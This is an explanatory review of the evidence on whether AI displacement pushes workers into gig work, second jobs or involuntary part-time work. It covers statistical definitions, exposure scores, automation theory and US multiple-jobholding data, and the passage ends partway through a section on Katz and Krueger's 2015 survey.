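# AI, Job Displacement and Precarious Work: The Evidence on Gig Labour, Multiple Jobs and Income Insecurity

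## Precarious work, gig work and AI exposure: what the terms mean

Precarious work is paid work with insecure tenure, unpredictable hours or pay, or few protections and benefits. A common worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it will leave more people doing such work. This worry combines three claims: that AI displaces workers or weakens their jobs; that those workers then move into gig work, second jobs or shorter hours than they want; and that their income then falls or starts to vary from month to month.

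Any one of these can be true without the others. A publisher might replace its translators with software, and the translators might all find permanent jobs elsewhere. Delivery apps might sign up thousands of new couriers because rents have risen. An accountant might leave a firm to freelance and earn more. Each link therefore needs its own evidence, but few researchers have data that follow people across more than one link. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, reviewed recent research on AI and the labour market and found that most of it deals with labour demand, meaning which jobs, skills and tasks employers will pay for. Research on how people move from one job to the next is much scarcer. According to *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), the standard models have a similar gap, because they compare the economy before and after a new technology and assume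 that displaced workers move straight into other work.

Displacement means the loss of a job or its tasks because a machine or program now does the work. Job cuts caused by falling sales are not displacement in this sense, even if the company's chief executive attributes them to AI.

### Precarious work and its neighbours

The sociologists Kalleberg and Vallas (2018), in *Probing Precarious Work*, describe precarious work as "uncertain, unstable, and insecure" and add that the workers, rather than the business, carry the risks. On a slow night in a restaurant, for example, the owner loses money if the waiters have fixed hours, but the waiters lose it if the manager can send them home early without pay. Scholars have not fully agreed on a definition, but *Decent Work*, a review from psychology, gives the four dimensions that most of them use: job security, the worker's bargaining power, benefits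 and legal protections, and pay.

All four describe how good or bad a job is, whereas official statistics mostly record the form of the arrangement. In the United States the main source is a supplement that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) occasionally adds to the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. According to BLS's *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note*, the supplement covers separately whether the job will last and what relationship the worker has with whoever pays. The terms below come from that supplement and from the CPS itself, except for gig work, which has no official definition.

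| Term | What decides it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary work ("contingent" in BLS tables) | The job itself will end, or the worker expects it to, for reasons other than the worker's own plans | A packer whom a shop takes on for the holiday season |
| On-call work | The employer calls the worker in only when it needs someone | A substitute teacher who checks each morning whether a school needs cover |
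| Temporary agency work | A staffing agency pays the worker | A bookkeeper whom an agency sends to cover a maternity leave |
| Contract-firm work | The employer supplies the worker to another company, usually just one, and usually at its site | A security guard who watches the same office block every day |
| Independent contracting | The worker operates as a contractor, consultant or freelancer | A writer who sells articles to several magazines |
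| Gig work | The worker does short, separately paid tasks or shifts, usually as self-employed and often through an app or website (a platform) | A driver who accepts rides through an app |
| Multiple jobholding | The person has two or more jobs in the same week, at least one of them for a wage or salary | A hospital porter who drives for an app at weekends |
| Involuntary part-time work ("part time for economic reasons") | The person works under 35 hours, wants and could take full-time work, and cites a cause such as slack business | A cashier whose store has cut her to 22 hours |

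In July 2023, 11.9 million people were independent contractors in their main job and 0.9 million worked for contract firms, according to BLS's *Employed people with contingent and alternative work arrangements* (2024).

None of these categories measures hardship. An engineer who designs control systems for water plants might work as an independent contractor, charge $160 an hour, have a two-year agreement with one client and turn others away. She would be counted in the statistics on alternative arrangements, although her work isn't precarious. A warehouse worker with a permanent, full-time job would appear in none of the rows above, even if his manager posts shifts three days ahead, changes them by text message, sends him home when orders are thin and gives him no paid sick leave. Those conditions make his job precarious.

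*Sustainable Employability of Emergency Nurses* treats precariousness as something any waged job can have, whatever the contract. *Precarious employment and its associations with perceived stress and self-rated health*, a Danish study, extends it to standard employees with unstable hours, little support or little control over their work. Kalleberg, writing for Social Science Space, counts unpredictable schedules and health plans with higher co-payments among the risks that employers shift to their own staff. Workers' preferences also differ by type of arrangement. In BLS's *Preference for arrangement by contingent status and alternative work arrangement*, 8 percent of independent contractors wanted a different arrangement, compared with 42 percent of on-call workers.

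### Where the categories overlap or leave people out

BLS does not count a job as contingent just because the worker plans to leave it. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* gives the example of a student who takes a restaurant job for the summer. His job is not contingent, because he could have kept it all year and someone else will fill it when he leaves. Agency work can also be lasting, as in the example of a man whose agency has placed him at a law firm where he can stay as long as he likes. BLS counts self-employed people as contingent only if they have been self-employed for a year or less and expect to stop within another year.

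Gig work is the most loosely defined of these terms. The US Government Accountability Office's *What's Trending in Gig Employment* (2019) noted that there was no federal definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has tried to count one part of gig work. Its article *Electronically mediated work* describes people who find short jobs through a company's website or app, are paid through that company and choose when and whether to work. These workers are hard to count in a survey, and BLS is still testing how to do it. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes a round of tests in late 2025 on questions about app-based work.

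Gig work does not require an app. A musician paid a fee for each wedding does gigs in the oldest sense. Online freelancing, such as writing or coding sold on Upwork or Fiverr, is gig work delivered over the internet.

Gig work also overlaps with independent contracting, but the two are not the same. A self-employed plumber with her own van and customers is an independent contractor, but most people would not call her a gig worker. An app's drivers may be classified as independent contractors even though the company sets the fares and assigns the trips, and whether that classification is correct is a legal question. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty on platform work that applies regardless of the answer. ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) covers anyone who does paid work that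 a digital platform organises or facilitates, online or in a particular place, whatever their employment status. Classification still matters because it helps decide which protections a worker can claim, and Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists correct classification among the gaps that the treaty addresses.

The count of multiple jobholders leaves out some people whom most of us would include. Under BLS's *Current Population Survey* handbook, a multiple jobholder must have at least one wage or salary job. This includes a teacher who delivers groceries in the evening, but not someone who drives for one app in the morning and delivers for another at night, self-employed in both. A cleaner who works in five private homes is also left out. The measure of involuntary part-time work has a similar limitation, because BLS adds up a person's hours across all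 jobs. A woman with two 20-hour jobs is therefore classified as a full-time worker, even if she would much prefer one full-time job.

BLS counts people as employed if they did even one hour of paid work as an employee in the survey week, or worked in their own business. An office worker who loses her job and drives for an app for a few hours that week counts as employed. The unemployment rate could therefore stay flat even if AI were moving large numbers of people from salaried jobs into gig work.

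### Survey answers and administrative records

Evidence on these kinds of work comes from surveys and administrative records. The CPS surveys about 60,000 households a month, and its interviewers can ask why people work the hours they do, whether they want more, and whether they expect the job to last. But one member of a household may answer for the others, and BLS acknowledges researchers' concern that words like "work" and "job" do not make people think of gig work. Administrative records are the data that tax, payroll or benefit systems produce as they run. They contain actual payments, often for millions of people, and sometimes allow researchers to follow one person for years. The Census Bureau, for instance, uses tax data to count businesses without employees, and BLS notes that many gig workers fit that description. Administrative records omit anything that doesn't pass through the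 system, such as cash that a handyman does not declare. A payroll company's files cover only its clients' employees, so a designer who leaves to freelance no longer appears in them. Tax returns also don't show why somebody worked 22 hours.

### Exposure scores, with an example

To connect any of these outcomes to AI, researchers need to know which workers AI could affect. Mostly they use an AI exposure score, a number for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the one that became the standard benchmark. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that splits about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 then judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes, at the same quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot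 alone would do it, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on the model, and 0 if neither would. The occupation's score is an average over its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight; Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, weight each task by its estimated share of working time:

exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × task rating)

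Here is an invented occupation, the insurance claims clerk.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Share × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing letters to customers | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Checking claims against the insurer's own records | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspecting damaged cars | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | | | **0.55** |

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks where AI helps the worker from tasks where it replaces the worker, so the 0.55 does not mean that 55 percent of clerks, or any, will lose their jobs. The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone uses AI, so a clerk whose employer bans chatbots still gets 0.55. Other researchers measure use directly, for example by matching chatbot conversations to O\*NET tasks. The 0.5 rating for tasks that need extra software is a convention. The clerk's score would be 0.40 if those tasks got no credit and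 0.70 if they got full credit. Because AI keeps improving, a score describes AI at one date. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) criticises studies that reuse old scores for this reason.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI pushes clerks into gig work, and she picks nursery assistants as a comparison group. They spend 10 percent of their time on notes to parents, which a chatbot could write, and the rest with the children, so their exposure score is 0.10. She follows 1,000 people from each occupation, even if they change jobs, and records the share who do any gig work in the year before a capable chatbot comes out and again two years after. These numbers are also invented.

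| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims clerks (exposure 0.55) | 6% | 11% | +5 points |
| Nursery assistants (exposure 0.10) | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | **+3 points** |

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the more exposed group and subtracts the change in the less exposed one. Here that gives (11 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 3 percentage points, or 30 of the 1,000 clerks. Comparing the clerks before and after gives 5 points, but gig work also grew among the nursery assistants, whom the chatbot hardly affected, so something else was raising it, perhaps higher rents or a new delivery app in town. Comparing the two groups only in the later year gives 1 point, which ignores the clerks' lower starting level. Real studies apply the method to hundreds of occupations, often sorted by exposure into five equal groups.

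The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They cannot test it directly, since nobody observes the world without the chatbot, but they can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If insurers hired too many clerks during the pandemic and then let them go, part of the 3 points is due to the pandemic. If former clerks crowd into nursery work and make it harder to earn a living there, some nursery assistants will take up gigs because of AI, and the estimate will be too small.

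Even if the assumption held perfectly, the finding that exposed workers took up more gig work would not show whether any insurer used a chatbot in place of a clerk, or whether the 30 clerks ended up poorer. Some of them may still have their old jobs and drive in the evenings.

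## Theory: how automation could make work less secure

Most economists who study automation start from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. The model shows why automation can reduce employers' total spending on labour in some cases but not in others. It does not include job security, so explaining how displacement could lead to gig work or second jobs requires further theory.

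### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt, which somebody has to design, spin, weave, dye, account for and sell. Imagine ordering all such tasks along a line, from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do. The line is one unit long and runs from N − 1 to N. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) is just the length of the people's stretch:

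labour share = N − I

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms, and the wage bill is everything they pay their employees. Automation moves I up the line. New tasks for people move N up, while the oldest tasks drop off the other end.

| | Value added | Labour share | Wage bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
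| AI takes over a tenth of all tasks; value added rises 5% | 105 | 0.5 | 52.5 |
| AI takes over a tenth of all tasks; value added rises 25% | 125 | 0.5 | 62.5 |
| Value added rises 5%, and new tasks restore the labour share | 105 | 0.6 | 63 |

The fall in the labour share from 0.6 to 0.5 is the displacement effect. Cheaper production also raises value added, which increases firms' demand for work that only people can do. This is the productivity effect. In this example, value added has to rise by 20 percent to keep the wage bill at 60. New tasks push the labour share back up, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. The model does not guarantee that the productivity and reinstatement effects will outweigh the displacement effect.

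The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated phone lines that replace customer service staff but do the job badly. Savings are larger where wages are high and workers are scarce. They suggest this might explain why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing quickly, than in the United States.

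Automation in one industry can also move activity into another. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labour on American farms, and the share of agricultural income paid to workers fell from 33 to 17 percent. But the economy was shifting towards industry, which paid workers a larger share of its income (47 percent in 1850 and 55 percent by 1890), and total demand for labour rose.

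Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the displacement of US labour by automation and its reinstatement through new tasks almost cancelled out from 1947 to 1987, at just under 0.5 percent of labour demand a year each. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. The two economists inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs could not explain, attributing falls to automation and rises to new tasks. If employers gained bargaining power for some other reason, such as weaker unions, this method would count the resulting fall in the labour share as automation.

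For insecure work, the bigger limitation is that Acemoglu and Restrepo model the total wage bill but not how a fall in it is spread across workers. A fall from 60 to 52.5 could mean that one worker in eight loses their job, that everyone takes a pay cut of an eighth, or that everyone works shorter hours. Their US figures also exclude self-employment income, which includes most gig earnings.

### Workers who cannot afford to wait

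Losing a job does less damage to someone who can live on savings or credit until they find a good one. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model this in *Inefficient Automation*. Automation lowers the wage in one occupation, and its workers start to leave. They leave gradually because chances to move come at random and some movers go through a spell of unemployment or retraining. Every mover is also permanently less productive in the new occupation, since some skills don't transfer. Income therefore drops and later partly recovers. Workers who expect the recovery would like to borrow against it, but the model limits borrowing, so their credit can run out when their income is lowest.

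Both obstacles are necessary for this result. If workers could change occupation instantly, the loss would be permanent, with no later recovery in income to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could cover their expenses until their incomes recovered. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too fast because they ignore what happens to displaced workers in the meantime. In one version of the model, workers who have run out of credit "rely excessively on mobility to self-insure", meaning they change occupation more than is efficient because they need the money.

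The model has no gig sector, but one would fit where displaced workers who can't borrow run out of savings before they find a similar job. Suppose a claims clerk loses a job that paid $4,000 a month, and finding a similar one takes six months. She has $5,000 in savings and needs $2,500 a month for rent and food. With a $10,000 loan, she could search for the whole six months. Without it, her money runs out after two, and driving for an app, which she can start within days, looks much better than waiting another four months for a good job.

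It is less clear how driving affects her after that, since in theory it could hurt or help. Driving takes time she could spend applying for jobs, and her skills may go stale. But the income might let her hold out for a job like her old one instead of accepting a worse permanent one.

Beraja and Zorzi think their mechanism matters most for technologies such as industrial robots, automated cashiers and self-driving vehicles, which tend to displace people with little money to fall back on. Language-based AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. I expect the mechanism to be stronger for taxi drivers than for translators.

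### Splitting jobs into contracts

Most jobs are bundles of tasks. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work in both jobs, but accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell because the remaining tasks were different.

Firms bundle tasks because passing work between people takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of professors who wipe their own whiteboards, even though a university could pay someone else far less to do it. Finding and briefing that person while the lecture waits would cost the university more than the professor's time. In the paper's model, a firm weighs this hand-off time against higher wages, since someone who can do several tasks earns more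 for the whole day, including the hours spent on the easy ones.

In a simplified example with invented figures, designing an advert takes a designer one hour at $60 an hour, and adapting it for twenty websites takes an assistant two hours at $20 an hour. Briefing the assistant and answering questions takes the designer another three hours, so the two separate jobs cost $280 (four hours at $60 and two at $20). One person with both skills costs $80 an hour and needs three hours, so the combined job is cheaper at $240. If AI writes the briefing and halves the three hours spent on hand-off, the separate jobs cost $190, and the firm splits the work.

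AI can also make jobs broader. If it does the hard part of a task and leaves a person to check the result, the task takes less skill, and one worker can cover several such tasks without earning a high wage. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no prediction about whether jobs will get narrower or broader. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) find that AI narrows jobs whose tasks are easy to separate, but helps the worker and protects their share of revenue where the tasks have to stay together. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a protected senior job can survive while the junior role that used to cover the automated task disappears.

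A narrower job can still be permanent, and it will become contract work only if buying that work from outside also gets cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is costly to find suppliers, agree terms and check the work in a market. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, which lower the cost of assembling work from outside suppliers. The paper also cautions that somebody still has to answer for the result. An insurer that buys damage reports from freelancers would have to defend them to customers and regulators, so it might prefer to have its own staff write them.

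The claims clerks in the previous section spend 30 percent of their time inspecting damaged cars. If AI took over the rest of their work at an insurer with 300 full-time clerks, 3,600 hours of inspections a week would remain. The insurer could employ 90 full-time inspectors, keep all 300 clerks for 12 hours a week each, or pay freelancers for each car they inspect. AI displaces the same amount of work in each case, but the second option creates involuntary part-time work and the third creates gig work.

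### When any worker will do

AI could also weaken workers' position without taking over any of their tasks. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model technology that makes the result depend less on who does the work. A good barista makes better coffee than a bad one, but the two get much the same coffee out of an automatic machine. If s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised, then

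output = (quality of the firm's technology)^s × (quality of the worker)^(1 − s)

Suppose the firm's technology scores 16, a strong worker scores 9 and a weaker one 4. With half the tasks standardised, the strong worker produces 12 units and the weaker one 8, a gap of 50 percent. With three quarters standardised, they produce 13.9 and 11.3, a gap of 22 percent. Both are more productive, but the firm has less reason to pay extra for the strong one. It can also fill vacancies quickly, which improves its outside option (its best alternative if a deal falls through) and so lowers pay.

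Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to American firms and then simulated what happens when they invest in standardisation. Output per worker at firms with more than 10,000 employees rose by over 25 percent, while wages there fell by about 8 percent. These lower-paid jobs are also easier to get. Workers' share of output falls only if some firms standardise more than others. If all firms were alike, a McDonald's worker threatened with dismissal could move to Burger King.

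In *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, the economist Seula Kim (2026) questions how widely the result applies, noting that the effect disappears unless a job keeps its value while it is vacant, like a machine waiting for an operator. Kim also asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardised more.

Freelancing differs from this setting because a client who needs one logo has no permanent vacancy to fill, but the intuition carries over. If AI helps weaker writers more than strong ones, a client will see less difference between their drafts and may choose the cheaper writer. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) make this argument in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* and report signs of it in Upwork contracts.

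### Crowding and weaker fallbacks

Displaced workers who turn to gig work can lower the pay of people already doing it. Suppose 1,000 drivers in a city share 3,000 trips an hour, and each trip pays the driver $12. Each driver makes three trips and earns $36 an hour before fuel and other car costs. If 200 displaced workers sign up, the same $36,000 is split among 1,200 drivers, and each earns $30. If robotaxis then take 10 percent of the trips, 2,700 remain and each driver earns $27, a quarter less than at the start. The newcomers account for two thirds of that loss and the robotaxis for one third.

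The example assumes that the fare and the number of trips people want stay fixed, that drivers share trips equally, and that no driver quits. The results depend heavily on these assumptions. The table starts after the 200 newcomers have joined and before there are any robotaxis.

| What changes | Trips an hour | Pay per trip | Drivers | Hourly earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3,000 | $12 | 1,200 | $30 |
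| Shorter waits attract 10% more trips | 3,300 | $12 | 1,200 | $33 |
| The app also cuts pay per trip to $10 | 3,300 | $10 | 1,200 | $27.50 |
| Drivers quit whenever they earn under $33 | 3,000 | $12 | 1,091 | $33 |
| The app refuses new drivers | 3,000 | $12 | 1,000 | $36 |

In the last two rows, drivers earn more only because other people have to find work elsewhere. Demand could also shrink, since displaced workers take fewer taxis. But robotaxis might attract new passengers with lower fares, in which case they would take fewer trips from drivers.

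Lower gig earnings can reduce pay in ordinary jobs too. Suppose a warehouse worker adds $50 an hour to her employer's revenue and would become a gig driver if she quit. If she and her employer split the difference equally, she gets $43 an hour when driving pays $36, $40 when it pays $30 and $38.50 when it pays $27. The fall in driving pay from $36 to $27 lowers her wage by $4.50 an hour, even if nothing in her warehouse is automated. This applies only to people who would drive if they quit. A nurse with three other hospitals nearby has a better alternative, and a union agreement or minimum wage may stop an employer from paying less.

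There is good evidence that alternatives affect workers' bargaining power within gig work. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, combined randomised pay experiments among Uber drivers with a natural experiment in access to a competing platform. Access to the competitor nearly doubled the response of drivers' Uber hours to changes in Uber's pay. From this, Caldwell and Oehlsen infer that the gap between the value drivers add and what they earn shrank from 68 to about 50 percent. The study covered drivers who gained an alternative, so applying its results to drivers who lose one is an extrapolation.

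Falling wages also make automation less attractive. If a machine costs $20 an hour and a worker $30, the firm saves $10 an hour by automating, but at a wage of $25 it saves only $5. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) discusses this effect, which comes from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, and notes that a labour market could correct itself this way only by making workers poorer.

### Routes that lead the other way

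The same technology could also create secure jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a fall in the price of AI in a Latin American economy where about half of workers are informal, or outside labour law and the tax system. If AI substitutes for formal staff, demand for them falls and more people work informally. If AI complements them, formal employment and wages rise. Workers in this model move freely between the two sectors until wages are equal, so it leaves out the pay cut that makes moving to informal work painful.

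In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgment, help them learn faster and make new tasks possible. They do not expect this to happen by itself, because firms and AI developers have stronger incentives to automate.

AI may also make it more profitable to work alone. A designer who no longer needs a bookkeeper or a copywriter could leave an agency and earn more. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes this possibility in a model where AI makes existing work cheaper and new projects worth attempting. In the model, founders work unpaid before they hire anyone, so job losses appear in payroll data before new jobs do. A sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts hired hours by 4.6 percent. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and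 recover after about seven years. The paper also cites studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI can help with founding a firm. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, an AI-training company, and so have a commercial interest in the subject.

A rise in self-employment would not by itself show that this route was operating, because four of the six routes in the table below can cause one. Hourly pay distinguishes these routes better. The table goes beyond the models in places, because few of them include hours or second jobs.

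| Route | Part-time share | Second jobs | Self-employment | Hourly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaced workers cannot borrow | Up, involuntarily | Up if people keep gigs after finding a worse job | Up soon after job loss, then partly down | Down, then partial recovery |
| Firms split jobs | Up if the remaining tasks don't fill a week | Up as people combine small jobs | Up if firms use contractors | Up or down, depending on the tasks left |
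| Skill matters less | No clear change | Up if people make up for lost pay | No clear change | Down, especially for skilled workers |
| Crowding and weaker fallbacks | No clear change | Up if people make up for lost pay | Up | Down, including for some who keep their jobs |
| Solo business pays better | Up, by choice | Up while people test a business | Up | Up on average, but uneven |
| Demand for staff rises | Down | Down | Down | Up |

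## Counting gig workers and multiple jobholders

Five of the six routes in the table above could raise the number of people with second jobs. In official US counts, the share of workers with more than one job has risen since 2020, but mostly back to its pre-pandemic level. The number of platform workers in US tax records tripled between 2019 and 2023. About nine tenths of that growth came before 2023, so little of it was due to ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022.

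### The monthly survey

In November 2026, 9.05 million Americans held more than one job, or 5.5 percent of everyone employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by selected demographic and economic characteristics*. A year earlier the figures were 9.47 million and 5.8 percent. BLS also publishes seasonally adjusted figures, which remove regular patterns such as Christmas jobs. Owens (2026), in *Full-time work is replacing part-time jobs across the U.S*, gives the adjusted figures for November 2026 as 8.85 million and 5.4 percent.

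The adjusted rate varied a good deal over the year before that. FRED's *Multiple Jobholders as a Percent of Employed* (2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from BLS, shows a rate of 5.4 percent in September 2025, 5.7 percent in November and 5.4 percent in December. The rate was down to 5.1 percent by February 2026 and back at 5.4 percent by August. The series has no figure for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped BLS from collecting that month's data.

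The shutdown may also have distorted the November 2025 figure for multiple jobholders. *Donald Trump's Economy*, a commentary from the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, noted that the unadjusted 5.8 percent was the highest share this century but said it could be an anomaly. The lower readings since then make that more likely.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond get slightly higher numbers. In *How Prevalent Is Holding Multiple Jobs in the Postpandemic Labor Market?* (September 2026), Kyle DeMaria and Urvi Neelakantan use individual survey responses to calculate a rate of 6.0 percent at the end of 2025 and 5.5 percent in July 2026. The published BLS rate for that July was 5.3 percent in FRED's unadjusted series. DeMaria and Neelakantan don't adjust for the season either, so seasonal adjustment can't explain the gap, and they don't offer an explanation.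 The gap is small enough not to matter for the trend as long as the start and end of a comparison come from the same source. Otherwise, a change of 0.2 points may only reflect the switch in sources.

The measured rise in multiple jobholding depends heavily on the starting month. The Richmond economists put the rate at 4.1 percent in April 2020, when lockdowns had closed the restaurants and shops where many people had their second jobs, so measuring from that month gives a dramatic rise.

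| Starting point | Rate then | Change to November 2026 (5.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1990s | 6 to 7% | Down 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| September 2008 | 5.3% | Up 0.2 points |
| August 2012 | 4.7% | Up 0.8 points |
| December 2018 | 5.1% | Up 0.4 points |
| April 2020 | 4.1% | Up 1.4 points |
| November 2025 | 5.8% | Down 0.3 points |

The mid-1990s and April 2020 figures come from the Richmond Fed, and the rest come from BLS tables for 2008, 2012, 2018 and 2025. With about 164 million people employed, a 1.4-point rise is 2.3 million more multiple jobholders and a 0.4-point rise is about 660,000 more. I would use December 2018 as the baseline, because the economy was not in recession or lockdown then. The Richmond Fed economists likewise describe the recent increase as a rebound, since the rate has stayed between about 5 and 6 percent for most of the past 25 years.

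Multiple jobholding also tends to rise in good times and fall in bad ones, since second jobs are easier to find when employers are hiring. This makes it hard to use as a measure of distress. In September 2008, during a recession, the rate was only 0.1 percentage points higher than a year before, and four years later it was clearly lower.

### Who has two jobs

In November 2026, 5.2 million of the 9.05 million multiple jobholders had one full-time job and one part-time job. Another 2.2 million had only part-time jobs, 375,000 had two full-time jobs, and most of the rest had hours that varied. The group with only part-time jobs most resembles the usual picture of precarious work. It shrank by about 300,000 over the year, which accounts for most of the fall in the total number of multiple jobholders. Women are more likely than men to have a second job (6.4 percent against 4.7 percent).

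DeMaria and Neelakantan also looked at income, education and type of employer. They grouped families by income in 2026 dollars:

| Family income | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $50,000 | 4.2% | 4.9% | +0.7 points |
| $50,000 to $150,000 | 4.7% | 5.6% | +0.9 points |
| $150,000 or more | 5.1% | 5.8% | +0.7 points |

Families with the lowest incomes have the lowest rate of multiple jobholding, and the middle group saw the largest rise. However, family income includes pay from second jobs, which DeMaria and Neelakantan estimate at about $19,900 a year. A family with $40,000 from one job would therefore move into the middle band if someone took a typical second job, and some "middle-income" multiple jobholders may be in that band only because of their second job.

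Graduates made up about 35 percent of multiple jobholders in the 1990s and roughly half in 2024. Some of this increase reflects the larger share of graduates in the workforce.

The differences between types of employer are larger. These are the rates by the worker's main job:

| Main employer | 2000–02 | 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own incorporated business | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Nonprofit organisation | 8.2% | 8.0% |
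| Local government | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| State government | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own unincorporated business | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Federal government | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| For-profit company | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| All employed | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The multiple jobholding rate rose only among owners of incorporated businesses, such as a consultant who has set up a company and also teaches a paid college course. In for-profit companies, where most Americans work and where one would expect AI to replace staff first, the rate is lower than it was two decades ago.

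Second jobs matter to the people who have them, but they are a small part of the economy. The Richmond economists calculate that even if multiple jobholders spent everything they earned from the jobs added since April 2020, that spending would explain only 0.68 percent of the growth in consumer spending.

### What the survey leaves out

The wage-job rule, people's narrow ideas of what a "job" is, and second-hand answers from relatives all lower the survey's count, so the Richmond Fed economists treat their rates as minimum estimates.

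Payroll records suggest how much the survey might undercount multiple jobholders. Employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau links these reports so researchers can see who has more than one employer. Bailey and Spletzer (2020), in *A New Measure of Multiple Jobholding in the U.S. Economy*, used the linked records to build an alternative series. In 2018, the last year they covered, nearly 8 percent of workers had more than one job, about 3 percentage points above the survey's rate. Second jobs supplied 27.8 percent of these workers' quarterly earnings, according to the paper's abstract.

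Part of the gap may come from the length of the window, because two jobs are more likely to overlap at some point in a quarter than in a single week. But the gap also widened over two decades, as the payroll rate rose and the survey rate drifted down. If the payroll series is accurate, second jobs were becoming more common well before ChatGPT was released.

A second job in these records is not necessarily a sign of hardship. Bailey and Spletzer (2021) report in a plain-language summary, *New Way to Measure How Many Americans Work More Than One Job*, that high earners' extra jobs tend to last, and suggest doctors who split their time between a practice and a hospital as likely examples.

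Even the 8 percent leaves out most gig work, because the records cover only wages. A nurse who works shifts at two hospitals counts, but one who drives for Uber after her hospital shift does not. Katharine Abraham, John Haltiwanger, Kristin Sandusky and James Spletzer compared household surveys with tax and other administrative records. According to the Richmond Fed brief, they found that many people whose records show self-employment report none in surveys, and that their share is growing. Between 2010 and 2016, the activity of businesses without employees in ground passenger transport, which includes ride-hailing, grew by nearly 300 percent, but almost none of that growth appeared in the CPS.

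Tax data for later years show the same pattern. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tabulates how many platform workers also received a W-2, the form that reports wages from an employer. Adding up its table gives 1.2 million people in 2019 and 3.9 million in 2023. Despite this increase of 2.7 million, the official count of multiple jobholders was almost unchanged, at 8.0 million in December 2018 and an average of 8.1 million in 2023.

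Tax records and the survey don't measure quite the same thing. Someone who left an office job in March and started delivering food in June would have tax forms for both jobs without having held them at the same time. Someone who delivered food on six weekends would probably have had no delivery work in any week the survey covered. Still, gig work can increase a lot without changing the official multiple-jobholding rate, which limits what we can conclude about AI from a flat rate.

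### Katz and Krueger's surge

In late 2015, the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger tried to find the missing workers by asking better questions. BLS had not run its supplement on contingent and alternative work since 2005, so they put a version of it to members of an online panel run by RAND, a research institute. In their survey, 15.8 percent of workers were independent contractors or worked on call, through agencies or for contract firms, compared with 10.7 percent in the 2005 supplement.

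The figure implied that all net growth in American employment over the decade had been in alternative work, and it was widely cited to support the claim that the traditional job was disappearing.

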